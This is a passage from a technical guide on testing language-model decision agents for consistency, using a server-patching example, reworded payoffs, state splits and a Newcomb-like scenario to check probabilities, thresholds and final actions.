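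*Rescaling the utilities.* Multiplying every loss by 10, so that patching is worth −100 and waiting −160, should change neither the action nor the stated probability. If either changes, the larger numbers may have made the model more cautious, or the code may contain a fixed limit, such as a rule that requires approval for any loss above 1,000. An agent that ignores utilities would also pass, so the test needs a second part. Raising only the loss from downtime, from the original 10 to 20, should make the agent wait at a probability of 0.08. The models that kept answering exam questions whatever the penalty would fail this part.

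One test is to *split a state in two*, for example by replacing "attackers try the flaw before the weekend" with "attackers first try it by Wednesday" and "attackers first try it on Thursday or Friday". The two probabilities should add up to the original one, and the action should stay the same. If the model gives 0.04 for the whole period but 0.03 for each part, the agent will patch because the total is 0.06, when it would have waited at 0.04.

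The code can also cause this failure. On DeLLMa's scale, an attack rated "unlikely" scores 2 and no attack, rated "very likely", scores 6, so the probability of an attack is 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25. If the model rates both parts of the split attack "unlikely", the total probability of an attack rises to (2 + 2) / (2 + 2 + 6) = 0.40, even though the model's rating hasn't changed.

A harder version of the test splits the cases by a hidden fact and compares the model's direct estimate with the one built from its estimates for each group, as Potash did. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* ran this check on its medical tasks and found that the models were typically much less consistent than a statistical model fitted to the data. Models that did well on the paper's tests of choices did not necessarily do well on this check, so it is still needed for a model that passes the overwriting test.

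*Reword the payoffs.* The eight wordings that Yamin and colleagues used can be adapted to the server. These four all imply a threshold of 0.05:

| Wording | What the prompt states |
| --- | --- |
| Intervention | Patching costs 10 and prevents a loss of 200 if attackers come |
| Insurance | A premium of 10 buys cover that pays for a loss of 200 if attackers come |
| Bet | A stake of 10 wins 190 if attackers come |
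| Ratio | Missing an attack is 19 times as bad as patching needlessly |

The code should compute the same threshold each time, and the agent should patch at a probability of 0.08. The test should check the threshold as well as the action, because some mistakes don't change the action in this case. If the model uses 200 instead of 190 as the cost of missing an attack, the threshold becomes 0.048 and the agent still patches. With a premium of 50 and a loss of 100, the same mistake gives a threshold of 0.33 instead of 0.50. Another version should replace one of the costs with an irrelevant sentence, to check that the scaffold asks for the missing cost instead of choosing.

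*One test poses a Newcomb-like case with two lists of states.* Strong models know Newcomb's problem, so the test should use another story. Suppose a hosting company has already reserved a powerful machine for the agent if it predicted that the agent would not also claim a small discount. The machine replaces the $1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem, the discount replaces the $1,000, and the prediction is 99% accurate. Half of the runs list the states as "machine reserved" and "machine not reserved", and the other half list them as "prediction right" and "prediction wrong".

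| Formula in the code | "Reserved" or "not reserved" | "Right" or "wrong" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Savage's, with no check on the states | Claim the discount | Don't claim it |
| Evidential | Don't claim it | Don't claim it |
| Causal | Claim the discount | Claim the discount |
| Policy-level, if the company ran the agent's code | Don't claim it | Don't claim it |

If the action changes with the list, the formula has not fixed which decision theory the agent follows. This is to be expected with Savage's formula, but it can also happen with a causal one. Suppose the machine has a 0.6 probability of being reserved. The prediction would be right with probability 0.6 if the agent didn't claim the discount and 0.4 if it did. Not claiming is worth 600,000 and claiming is worth 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 1,001,000 = 601,000, so the agent should claim. But if the model gives 0.99 for both probabilities,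 because it has read that the company is usually right, the code will calculate 990,000 for not claiming and 11,000 for claiming, and the agent will decline the discount.

The log should therefore include the probabilities, the recommendation and the final action. If the probabilities are the wrong kind, the designer has to change the questions. If the code recommends claiming the discount under both lists but the model declines it, better questions won't help, and the designer has to stop letting the model choose the final action.
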